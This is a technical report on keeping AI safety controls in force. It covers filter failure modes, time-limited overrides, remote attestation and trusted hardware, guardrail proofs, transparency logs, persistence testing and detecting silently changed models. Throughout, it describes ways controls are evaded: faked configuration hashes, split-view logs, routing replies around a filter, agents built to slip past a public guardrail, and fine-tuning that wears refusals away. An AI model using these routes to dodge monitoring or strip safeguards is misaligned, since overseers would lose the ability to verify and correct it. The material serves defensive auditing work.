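| Example | Google's protections that customers cannot change | The shop's gateway | A learned refusal to explain how to build a weapon |
| Who can remove it | The provider | The operator | Whoever can retrain or replace the model |
| Who can repair it quickly | The provider | The operator | Usually nobody, since a fix takes more training |
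| Main way around it | Using a different service | Connecting directly to the model | Prompts that weaken the refusal |

If a control such as a filter runs on the provider's servers, the provider can enforce its own rules, but it can also tighten the filter without warning or refuse an exemption that the operator legitimately needs. Moving the filter to the operator's environment protects the operator from both, but the provider then has to rely on a contract to keep the filter on.

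A refusal trained into the weights works even if someone bypasses the gateway. If the provider keeps the weights, the operator cannot remove the refusal, but also cannot easily adjust it for an unusual legitimate use. If the operator has the weights, it can retrain the model, and the provider has no technical way to recall the copy. Testing is needed to determine how much of the refusal survives retraining.

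### One faulty file, two kinds of failure

A system that has blocked an unauthorised file and has no valid one can stop (fail closed) or carry on without the control (fail open). An outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, shows that engineers may not know in advance which the system will do.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which website owners can use to block automated visitors. The model relies on a file listing the traits of a request that it considers, called features. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that engineers changed the permissions on a database that morning, and the query that generates the file began to return duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the faulty version exceeded the software's limit of 200.

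Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic-handling software, so two versions were reading the same file. The new version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The old version reported no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those that did not use it were unaffected.

The new version in effect failed closed, though because of an unhandled error rather than by design. The old version is harder to classify because traffic kept flowing without a working control, as when a system fails open, but bot-blocking rules blocked people because of the useless score. In the shop's filter, a low score means a reply is safe, so if the same kind of fault gave every reply a violence score of 0, the gateway would release them all without an error. The shop should therefore program the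 gateway to treat a missing score as a fault, not as a zero.

A signature would not have prevented the outage, because Cloudflare's own systems produced the file and would presumably have signed it. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes, and at first only some were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This made the problem hard to diagnose, and staff initially suspected an attack. They restored most traffic by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began, by distributing an earlier version of the file.

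Cloudflare has since adopted a policy it calls "fail stale", under which software that cannot read a new configuration keeps using the last one that worked. If there is no such configuration, the software fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to fail open. Failing stale would suit the shop too, unless it has withdrawn the previous policy as unsafe, in which case the gateway should stop.

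The company also now releases most configuration changes gradually and automatically reverses those that cause problems. For a safety filter, this works only if the monitoring measures what the filter blocks, because a gateway that released every reply would still have a low error rate.

### Locks that prevent repairs

A control that is hard to change is also hard to repair. The original certificates for Secure Boot on Windows began to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a computer without the new certificates still starts normally but can no longer receive fixes for flaws in the early boot process. The NSA says that after the BlackLotus malware appeared, many devices did not have enough memory for all the entries needed to block the vulnerable bootloaders.

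Mistakes can also lock out the owner. If an organisation signs an App Control policy without naming who may sign updates, it cannot modify or disable the policy, and the computer fails to start. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers could not log in to the control panel because the login page relied on another Cloudflare security product that had failed.

Quick repairs are also risky. Cloudflare acknowledged that configuration changes meant to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability caused another outage on 5 December 2025, lasting about 25 minutes. After the November outage, the company planned more "kill switches" that can turn off a faulty feature everywhere. A kill switch for a safety control is useful in an emergency, but it also gives an intruder a quick way to turn the control off.

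### Overrides that end by themselves

Suppose the shop recalls a kettle that has burned several customers, and the filter withholds the warning because it describes injuries. Waiting for a full round of tests would leave people using the kettle. The shop needs to relax the filter quickly without forgetting to restore it, as staff at Buncefield did with the safety switch. It could proceed as follows:

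1. An employee requests a threshold of 0.7 for replies about the kettle and records the reason.
2. A manager signs a temporary policy, version 8, that expires in four hours. She also signs version 9, which contains the January settings.
3. The gateway loads version 8 and records the change in a log that neither person can edit.
4. After four hours, the gateway stops accepting version 8 and loads version 9.
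5. Another employee confirms that every copy of the gateway is using 0.5 again.

The manager signs version 9 in advance because rollback protection would reject the original version 7. Once version 9 is running, the same protection stops anyone from reusing the override. The gateway should get the time from a source outside the server, or an administrator could prolong the override by setting the server's clock back.

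Some Windows overrides expire automatically. One start-up option suspends code integrity checks for a single session, although it suspends all of them, including those that aren't causing trouble. Microsoft's instructions for removing the firmware lock include suspending disk encryption for three restarts and turning off Secure Boot, which stays off until someone remembers to turn it back on.

Emergency access also has to work when ordinary systems fail. Cloudflare had restricted its "break glass" routes, which bypass normal access controls, to a handful of people with few tools. It has since built backup routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. Wider access speeds up repairs but gives attackers more accounts to steal, so the shop should log each use and review it promptly.

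Overrides add to the time during which the filter may not work as evaluated. If the shop permits at most *m* overrides of length *L*, the earlier limit of *n*(*d* + *r*) becomes *n*(*d* + *r*) + *mL*. Six four-hour overrides a year would add a day, and the assurance case should state this even though procedure P allows the overrides. If staff keep requesting the same override, the threshold is probably wrong, and the shop should test and approve a permanent change.

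## How can someone outside the system check which configuration is running?

Suppose the outside auditor who accepted the online shop's assurance case in January wants to check in June that the filter still uses the approved settings, but has no access to the shop's servers. The shop could send the hash of its policy file, and the auditor could compare it with the hash in the approved baseline. If anyone had edited the file, the two hashes would differ.

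But a matching hash shows only that the sender has the approved hash. An engineer who had raised the threshold to 0.9 could program the gateway to send January's hash to anyone who asked. Even if nobody intended to deceive the auditor, the hash could be misleading, because the gateway might hash the policy file while an environment variable overrides the file's settings. The auditor needs a report that the shop cannot produce on its own.

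### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, the server's processor or a separate security chip signs a description of the software and settings that the server loaded. It signs with a private key that the server's owner is not meant to be able to extract.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define the roles in this process. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published the document as information rather than as a standard. Suppose the shop's provider delivers the language model in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only to servers with approved settings. The roles would then be:

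- **Attester:** the shop's server, which produces evidence about itself.
- **Verifier:** the auditor, who checks the evidence.
- **Relying party:** the provider, which uses the auditor's result to decide whether to release the key.
- **Endorser:** the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the hardware.

The check would work as follows:

1. The auditor sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce.
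2. The server's hardware signs the nonce together with its measurements, which are hashes of the code and settings the server has loaded.
3. The auditor uses the manufacturer's certificates to check the signature, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. The auditor compares the measurements with the approved values from January.
5. The auditor sends a signed result to the provider, which decides whether to release the key.

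Without the nonce, the shop could save a good report from January and send it again in June. The provider can also set its own rules for using the result. For example, it might refuse a result more than a day old, or allow a server that failed the check to run with fewer tools.

Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to accept any value in an approved set or range. If the shop has shown that every threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 is safe, the auditor could accept them all. But the auditor can't tell from a file's hash alone whether its threshold is in that range, so the server would have to report the threshold itself, or the auditor would need a list of the hashes of all approved files.

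### Measuring the filter

Measured boot records what software starts and leaves the verifier to judge it, whereas secure boot blocks unapproved software. Each layer of software measures the next before starting it. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the core of the operating system. The operating system could then measure the shop's gateway before starting it. If the gateway started first, a modified version could falsify its own measurement.

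The hardware can combine the measurements in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. For each file, it replaces the register's value *r* with

*r*′ = H(*r* ‖ H(file)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. If the server loads the gateway, the classifier and then a policy file with a threshold of 0.9, the final value differs from the approved one. The engineer has no practical way to find another file that would bring it back.

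The measurement is only useful if it covers everything that can weaken the filter:

| What to measure | What someone could otherwise change unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Firmware, bootloader and operating system | The data that the gateway receives |
| Gateway program | The code that compares scores with the threshold |
| Policy file | The threshold itself |
| Classifier and the files that prepare text for it | How the filter scores replies |
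| Start-up commands and environment variables | An override of the policy file |
| Public key for checking policy signatures | Who can approve a new policy |
| Language model and system prompt | The replies that reach the filter |

The gateway should read the policy file once, then hash and use that copy. If it read the file again after hashing it, someone could replace the file between the two reads.

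Existing designs for AI systems measure similar items. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes measuring the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template, the software that runs the model and the security settings. The system built for *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) measures items including software images, start-up commands and the storage attached to each program.

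### Trusted execution environments

Measured boot alone does not stop an administrator from changing the threshold in memory after the server starts. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this by isolating part of the computer and encrypting its memory. Older versions protected individual programs, while newer ones protect whole virtual machines. Some can also extend this protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models. The shop could put the gateway, classifier and language model in one of these environments.

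The shop could still run an approved copy to answer the auditor and a modified copy to serve customers. To prevent this, the approved environment can generate its own key pair when it starts and include the public key in the signed report. Customers' devices then encrypt their messages with that key, so the modified copy cannot read them. The devices need software that checks the report.

jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe a small journal service that works this way. Before sending anything, the user's device checks signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and the software that the server started. The approved values are part of the open-source app, so the company cannot change them without releasing a new version that everyone can see. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

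Large AI services are only starting to offer this. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon rent out trusted execution environments but do not offer them through their main services for calling AI models. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began testing a service that runs its models in "attested confidential environments" with a small group of business customers.

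Researchers disagree about how practical this is for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls running the whole process in these environments impractical because memory is limited and performance is slower, and proposes spot checks instead. But Shiina and colleagues ran a model with 32 billion parameters on a single protected GPU, so the objection now applies mainly to larger models.

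### Attestable Audits

An auditor may also want to link test results to the model that customers use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to do this when the provider won't share its model and the auditor won't share its test questions. It has three stages:

1. **Preparation (optional):** A trusted execution environment compresses the model so that it needs less memory. It signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
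2. **Audit:** The provider and auditor send the encrypted model and encrypted tests to a new environment. The environment runs the tests, releases only an overall result, and publishes a signed statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the tests.
3. **Use:** Another environment loads the model for customers and shuts down if its hash doesn't match the audited one. With each reply, it signs a statement linking the prompt, reply, model and audit result.

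The design is meant to resist attackers who can alter network traffic or who have administrator or physical access to the computer. It doesn't prevent attackers from making the service unavailable or from using prompts to extract information about the model. Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in the prototype.

The researchers tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering summarisation, general knowledge and toxic content. The tests were slow and expensive because Amazon's environment could not use a GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. On an ordinary processor without the protection it cost $2.61, about 22 times the GPU price, so adding the protection more than doubled the cost. Schnabl and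 colleagues expect a version that uses protected GPUs to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

Compression also affected the results, with the compressed model scoring 51.4% on the knowledge test and the uncompressed model scoring 58.9% on the GPU. The design allows a provider to audit the compressed model and give customers the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. For a safety claim near its limit, such as the shop's 99% target, the auditor should insist on testing the version that customers will use.

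The prototype tested a language model without a separate output filter. To use the method, the shop would have to put the gateway, classifier and policy file inside the environment and include them in the hashes. Otherwise the signed result would remain valid after someone removed the filter.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a developer who claims to run a public safety filter, or guardrail, but skips it, modifies it or sets it up wrongly. Users need to detect this without seeing the developer's private agent, including its system prompt.

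The guardrail and its settings are part of a public "wrapper" program that runs in a trusted execution environment. The hardware measures the wrapper, then loads the private agent without measuring it. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs.

For a user's message *x* and reply *r*, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement *m* and the value *d* = H(*x*, *r*). The user calculates the expected *m* from the published code and checks that *d* matches the conversation. If the developer had loosened a threshold in the guardrail's settings, the signed *m* would not match the expected one.

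The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. The check detected every change. These results show that the software compares signatures and hashes correctly, but the researchers did not try to trick the guardrail or break out of the wrapper in these tests.

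The guardrail and the agent's replies took 25% to 38% longer than without the protection, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, because the environment needed more memory. This adds about $1,600 a year for a server that runs all the time.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the result as a proof of safety. The guardrail can run as promised and still miss harmful content. In their tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. The guardrail's code has to be public, so a malicious developer can study it and design an agent whose harmful replies get through. A bug in the wrapper could also let the agent run commands that bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest accepting only agents made of text prompts, with no executable code.

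Their experiments had two further gaps. Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside company's service, so the measurement *m* covered only the code that called the model and would have stayed the same if that company had replaced the model. In a demonstration on Telegram, the hardware signed only the reply, without the user's message. A user who asked whether to invest $20,000 in a new cryptocurrency could confirm that the reply had passed through the guardrail, but not that the agent had written it in response to that question.

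### Public logs of approved versions

Remote attestation works only if the verifier has the right approved values. If the shop supplies them, it could give the auditor the hash of a policy with a threshold of 0.9. Bicakci considers this a conflict of interest and recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved values. He also proposes publishing the list in a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without detection.

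Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. If someone changes an old entry, the root changes too. A reader who has saved an earlier root can ask the log's operator to prove that the current log only adds entries to the earlier one. Checking that one entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes.

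Suppose the shop shows the auditor a policy with a threshold of 0.5 but uses 0.9 for some customers. If those customers' devices reject any configuration that isn't in the log, the shop has to publish the second policy there too, where the auditor can see it. The log makes it much harder for the shop to approve a bad policy secretly, though the shop can still approve one openly.

The hash of a policy file may reveal the threshold if the rest of the file is public, because anyone can try every two-digit value and see which one produces the same hash. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file and sharing that string only with the auditor.

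A dishonest log operator could show the auditor one version of the log and customers another, which is called a split view. The operator could also show someone an old version. Readers can detect both by comparing roots with each other, or by relying on independent witnesses who check the log and sign its roots.

Shiina and colleagues point out that running a log in a trusted execution environment does not by itself prevent a split view. The operator could run two genuine copies, write to one and show users the other, and both would pass attestation. Their system, CORDE, gives each log its own key and fixes that key in the AI service's configuration. Users check the key before sending data and again when reading the log, so they know the service writes to the log they are reading.

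CORDE records the data an AI service sends to outsiders rather than the service's approved settings, but the shop's log would need the same link. In one test, all 13,402 requests the agent sent to outside tools matched entries in the log. Recording the requests slowed tasks by only 0.44%, not counting the overhead of the trusted execution environment.

### Changes and routes that attestation can miss

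Birkholz and colleagues note that a system's state can change immediately after it produces a report. If the shop's gateway reloads its policy file every hour, a measurement from start-up is weak evidence of the threshold in use that afternoon. The gateway could load new settings only when it restarts, or add each new file to the measurement register before using it. The auditor would then have to request a new report after each change.

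In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) also argue that a single check is not enough for AI agents, whose settings can change between registration and use. A certificate that identifies the running program does not guarantee what the program will do next.

A stronger method is to collect evidence about each run of a program. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes "proof of execution", in which protected hardware monitors a program, stops it if someone tampers with it, and signs a proof only if it finishes correctly. Proof-of-Guardrail also produces evidence for individual replies, but its users have to trust that the wrapper has no exploitable bugs.

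A measurement of stored settings also misses settings sent with each request, such as the filter named in a Microsoft request header. A measured gateway should reject such headers or state in the signed report which filter it used.

The shop could also bypass the filter by sending some customers' messages to another model. The gateway's report would still be accurate, but those messages would never reach the gateway. If the provider releases the decryption key only to environments that include the filter, the shop cannot run the provider's model without the filter, but it could use a different model. Customers would notice the switch only if they expected a signed report with every reply. Otherwise, an outsider would have to look for differences in the assistant's behaviour.

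Harmless changes also affect the measurements. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that any configuration change produces a different report, so the auditor would need new approved values even for a routine security fix. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates among the remaining challenges.

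### Flawed hardware and trust in its maker

Researchers have broken trusted execution environments in several ways. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from a computer's activity, interrupt protected programs in harmful ways, or confuse the processor about where it stores data. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware. The signed report can include the firmware version, which lets the verifier refuse computers without the fix, as jer and extro's app does. Checking the version does not protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

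People with physical access to a computer have more ways to attack it, so an organisation may trust computers in its own locked building more than those elsewhere. The lock gives an auditor little reassurance, however, because the organisation holds the key and is one of the parties that might cheat.

The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Someone who steals the keys the manufacturer uses to vouch for its chips, or copies a chip's private key at the factory, can sign false reports. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors, so each reader can choose which result to trust. But this gives more systems access to the secret model and tests, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

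A zero-knowledge proof mathematically proves that a computer ran a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data it used. This method would avoid relying on the chip's maker, but Bicakci considers it too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

### Attestation on an isolated network

Remote attestation doesn't require an internet connection. An organisation can run the verifier inside an isolated network and bring in the manufacturer's certificates, the approved values and lists of revoked certificates on a disk. The verifier and relying party can be the same computer. Nonces work without an accurate clock, which is useful if the server cannot get the time from outside the network.

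Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways an organisation can limit trust to its own computers. It can store each computer's public key in the verifier, or run its own endorser that vouches only for computers it owns. Both methods keep out unknown computers, but an outside reviewer has to trust the organisation. An operator that controls the endorser could vouch for a program that imitates a secure chip, and one that controls the approved values could add the hash of a policy with a threshold of 0.9.

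The people an outside reviewer has to believe therefore depend on what leaves the network:

| What the reviewer receives | Who or what the reviewer must trust |
|---|---|
| A statement that the check passed | The operator, its verifier and its approved values, as well as the hardware |
| The signed hardware report | The chip and its manufacturer |
| Results from the reviewer's own verifier inside the network | The chip, its manufacturer and the verifier's protection against tampering |

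In every case, the reviewer also needs evidence that the measured server is the one doing the work. The operator may refuse to release the full hardware report, because details such as firmware versions could help an attacker. It could release a summary instead, but the reviewer would then have to trust whoever prepared it.

Delays also weaken the evidence. Suppose a reviewer sends a nonce by courier on Monday and receives the signed report on Thursday. The report shows that the server had loaded the approved settings when it signed the nonce, sometime between those days. A dishonest operator could load them just long enough to sign it. A tamper-resistant verifier that the reviewer leaves inside the network could send new nonces at unpredictable times and store the signed answers for the reviewer's next visit. The operator would then have to keep the approved settings loaded or risk a failed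 or missing answer.

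## Which tests show that a control persists?

Remote attestation can show an auditor which settings a server loaded, but not what the filter will do after a power cut or whether anyone at the shop would notice if it stopped working. The shop needs persistence tests to find that out. In some, testers deliberately cause an event such as a power cut to see whether the control survives or its loss sets off an alarm. Others check the running control at regular intervals.

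There appears to be no agreed set of tests for whether a control persists in an AI system, so organizations have to adapt tests from IT operations, security and industrial safety.

### Tests before deployment

The shop first needs a quick way to check whether the filter still uses a threshold of 0.5. It could keep two "marker" replies from January, one that the classifier scored at 0.51 and one at 0.49. A tester feeds them to the gateway in place of the model's output and watches a test customer's screen. The gateway should withhold the first and release the second. If someone has raised the threshold to 0.55, both will appear. Markers this close together work only if the classifier gives the same text the same score every time. If scores vary slightly between servers, the markers need to be further apart.

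The shop could then run the following plan on a copy of the system that serves only test accounts but is connected to the real alarms.

| Event | What the tester does | The filter passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Restarts every gateway, then cuts the power to one | No reply goes out before the policy file and classifier load, and the markers then give the right results |
| Update | Installs the next version of the gateway | The markers give the right results, and only approved settings differ from the baseline |
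| Restore from backup | Restores a backup that is older than the current policy | The gateway refuses the old policy and sends no replies until it has the current one |
| Failover | Switches off the main server while test messages are arriving | The second server gives the right marker results from its first reply |
| Expired certificate | Sets the clock past the expiry date of the certificate for the policy-signing key | The gateway keeps the last approved policy or stops, and staff receive an alert within an hour |
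| Missing policy file | Deletes the file and restarts the gateway | Customers see the phone number and no model replies |
| Attempted change | Tries to set the threshold to 0.9 as a customer, support worker, engineer, cloud administrator and AI agent | Only a change approved under procedure P takes effect, and the log shows every attempt |
| Deliberate removal | Routes replies around the filter without warning the staff on duty | Someone restores the filter or stops the replies within 70 minutes |

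The 70-minute limit in the last row comes from the shop's existing assurance case. The restart test checks for the kind of failure that occurred on the Cambrian Coast line, where a signalling computer restarted without its speed limits. In the restore test, the gateway might accept the old policy if the backup also contains an old copy of the version counter that protects against rollback.

Tests can leave a control disabled, as happened at Buncefield. Each test should therefore end by running the markers again, and a second person should confirm the result.

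Most of these events come from established practice. IT teams rehearse restarts, restores and failovers, security testers try forbidden actions from each type of account, and process plants trip safety devices on purpose. But IT teams mainly check whether the service comes back, so a gateway that came back without its filter would pass. The markers, the pass criteria, and the use of expired certificates and missing files to test an AI filter are proposals by analogy. There seems to be no published evidence of how many real losses such a plan would catch.

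The plan also tests only one event at a time. The eight events make 28 possible pairs, and some of these are likely to occur together. For example, a power cut could cause a failover and a restart within minutes. The CrowdStrike crash happened only because several faults coincided, so the shop should test at least the most likely combinations.

### How often to check a running filter

Passing every test in January doesn't rule out a silent loss in April. Suppose such losses happen at an average rate of λ per year, and the shop checks the filter at intervals of *T*. A loss is equally likely at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 before someone finds it. The filter is therefore out of force for a share of the time equal to about

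λ*T*/2.

Safety engineers use the same formula for equipment that can fail unnoticed, and they call the periodic check a proof test. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, takes the formula from the European edition of IEC 61508 and assumes that repair times are short compared with *T*.

With one loss every two years, λ is 0.5. At the earlier rates of 600 replies an hour, around the clock, and one violent reply in 1,000, the formula gives these yearly averages:

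| Time between checks | Time without the filter | Violent replies that reach customers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 22 days | About 320 |
| 7 days | 42 hours | About 25 |
| 1 day | 6 hours | About 4 |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | Fewer than 1 |

HSE limits the formula to safety functions that are needed no more than once a year. A rarely needed shutdown valve may fail and be repaired before anyone needs it. But the shop's filter has something to block about every 100 minutes, so almost any day-long gap will let violent replies through. λ*T*/2 gives the share of time the filter provides no protection, and the shop has to multiply that by the traffic to estimate the harm.

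IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, requires plants to calculate how often to test rather than pick a convenient date, as quoted in *How to decide the proof test frequency?* by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy. Plants can estimate the failure rate, λ, from failure records. No comparable records seem to exist for AI filters, so one loss in two years is only an assumption, and it may be optimistic. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. At three losses a year, daily checks would leave the shop without its filter for 36 hours a year instead of six.

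A check can also miss a loss. If each check notices it with probability *d*, the shop needs 1/*d* checks on average. The first comes *T*/2 after the loss on average, and each further check adds *T*, so the mean delay is

*T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

For a daily check that notices half of all losses, the mean delay is 36 hours, compared with 12 hours for a perfect check.

That formula assumes every check has a fresh chance of finding the loss. Some losses stay hidden however often the shop repeats the same check. If an engineer names a weaker filter in the header of requests from the mobile app, a test that uses only the website will never find it. *Safety*, a trade article on proof tests, defines proof test coverage as the fraction of hidden dangerous failures that a test is capable of finding. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, split the calculation accordingly. With coverage *C*,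 a test interval *T* and a thorough overhaul at the longer interval *T*₂, the share of time without protection is about

*C*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *C*)λ*T*₂/2.

Suppose the shop's daily check can find 90% of losses, and the rest wait for the yearly re-approval of the whole system. The losses the daily check can find leave the shop without the control for about five hours a year, and the rest for about nine days. Checking hourly would shorten only the five hours, so the shop would gain much more by adding the mobile app to the daily check.

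### How many probes to send

Checking the markers requires access to the gateway. An auditor with only a customer account must instead send prompts, called probes, and count the violent replies. The count varies from run to run because the model generates a new reply each time.

Suppose the auditor has 60 probes that reliably draw borderline violent replies from the model. The filter should block 98% of them, slightly less than its target for ordinary violent replies. The auditor raises an alarm if four or more get through. If *p* is the chance that a probe's reply gets through, the chance of an alarm is

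1 − Σ C(60, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 3,

where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* probes from 60.

| Share of probes the filter really blocks | Chance of an alarm in one run | Mean delay with daily runs |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (working properly) | 3%, all false | None |
| 96% | 22% | 4 days |
| 90% | 86% | 16 hours |

With a 3% chance of a false alarm per run, a daily run would produce about a dozen false alarms a year. Staff who investigate a dozen alarms and find nothing may stop reading them. One remedy is to repeat the run immediately and act only if both runs raise an alarm. False alarms would then occur about once every two and a half years, but the chance of detecting a fall to 90% on a given day would drop from 86% to 74%.

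These figures assume that the 60 probes are independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) warns that a model's answers to paraphrases of one question are correlated, so it counts each question, not each paraphrase, as the independent unit. If the auditor wrote ten questions and paraphrased each one six times, the six versions of a question might all get through or all fail. In that extreme case, the false alarm rate would rise to 18% and the chance of detecting a fall to 90% would drop to 65%.

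Kaplan also recommends running the test twice on an unchanged system. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. He did this for 40 versions of two small models, using 30 questions about self-interest with six paraphrases each. The difference between the two runs was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, about as many as he expected. The smallest change the test could detect was about three percentage points when a model gave the preferred answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points when the answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. An auditor who reports "no change" should also state how large a change the test could have missed.

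### Detecting a changed model from outside

An operator who buys access to a model on someone else's servers gets little but text from its interface (API). The provider may replace the model, compress it to save money or edit a hidden system prompt without saying so. Researchers have developed increasingly cheap ways to detect such changes.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, statistically compared two sets of replies, one from the provider and the other from a trusted copy of the model or from the same provider at an earlier date. Their test measures how many characters or tokens differ between replies, and checks whether replies from different sets differ more than replies within a set. With ten samples per prompt, it detected altered models with a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024 they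 applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced output that differed from what Meta's released weights produced.

The test was too expensive to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by using log probabilities, which some services return and which give the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, on a log scale. They send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for the 2024 test. The method could also detect a model altered by a single step of further training.

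Researchers monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. An operator that relies on an outside model could use this rate as a first estimate of how often the provider changes something. It is not an estimate of λ, because most of the changes probably had no effect on safety. The researchers also could not confirm the changes. Two providers did not reply to their questions, and two others declined to give details.

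Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, designed a method that needs only the model's text output, because only 23% of the services they could reach returned log probabilities. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The method matched the accuracy of the best earlier text-only test at about a thirtieth of the cost. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes in eight of 53 services. One provider's public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

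A monitor can also add up weak evidence over time. The monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collects 800 short replies at each check and compares them with a baseline. It combines the results of successive checks and reports a change once the total evidence passes a limit. In controlled trials with hourly checks, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and a compressed model at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in the temperature setting, which controls how random the replies are. In a test of one model at several commercial providers, it recorded a change at almost every check of one provider and none at the company that had created the model.

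All these tests work best when a change affects every request, but a provider could send only one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by scoring how surprising each reply would be from the advertised model. It adjusts for harmless differences in settings, which affect all the replies, then counts the replies that are still very surprising. With 200 requests and one in ten going to a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. Two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, never detected it under comparable conditions. On 26 services that made no substitutions, the new test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

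In one of the 16 experiments, however, the test caught the substitute only 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. That substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so the method doesn't work for models whose developers keep the weights private.

These methods detect changes but don't show whether they matter. Replacing hardware can trigger the same alert as deleting a safety instruction. The methods can also miss the change that would worry the shop most, a higher violence threshold. The model will answer the letter "x" exactly as before, because the filter wouldn't have blocked that reply at the old threshold either. An operator should use these tests to monitor the model and its system prompt, and check the threshold with probes that trigger the filter.

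### Safeguards trained into the weights

An operator that holds the model's weights may weaken a learned refusal without meaning to. For example, a shop might do this by fine-tuning its assistant (training it on extra examples) to answer in the right tone.

Kaplan tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers. He trained copies on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The original model refused 87% of a set of 35 clearly harmful requests unrelated to the training. A copy trained only on correct medical advice refused 79%, but with so few requests that drop could be chance. A copy trained only on harmful advice refused 62%.

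The copy trained on 75% harmful advice gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning switched on and 42% with it switched off, even though the weights were identical. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so the approved baseline should include the reasoning setting, and the shop should test the model in every mode it might use. Kaplan studied only two small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

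Safeguards are harder to preserve against someone who is trying to remove them. Developers of protective methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. According to *TamperBench* (2026), when other teams test the best of these methods, the protection lasts only several hundred steps. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines six defences and concludes that protection wears away as training continues. Anyone with the weights can choose how long to train after the model is released, when the developer can no longer change the defence. Showing that a refusal survived 500 steps is therefore not evidence that it would survive 5,000.

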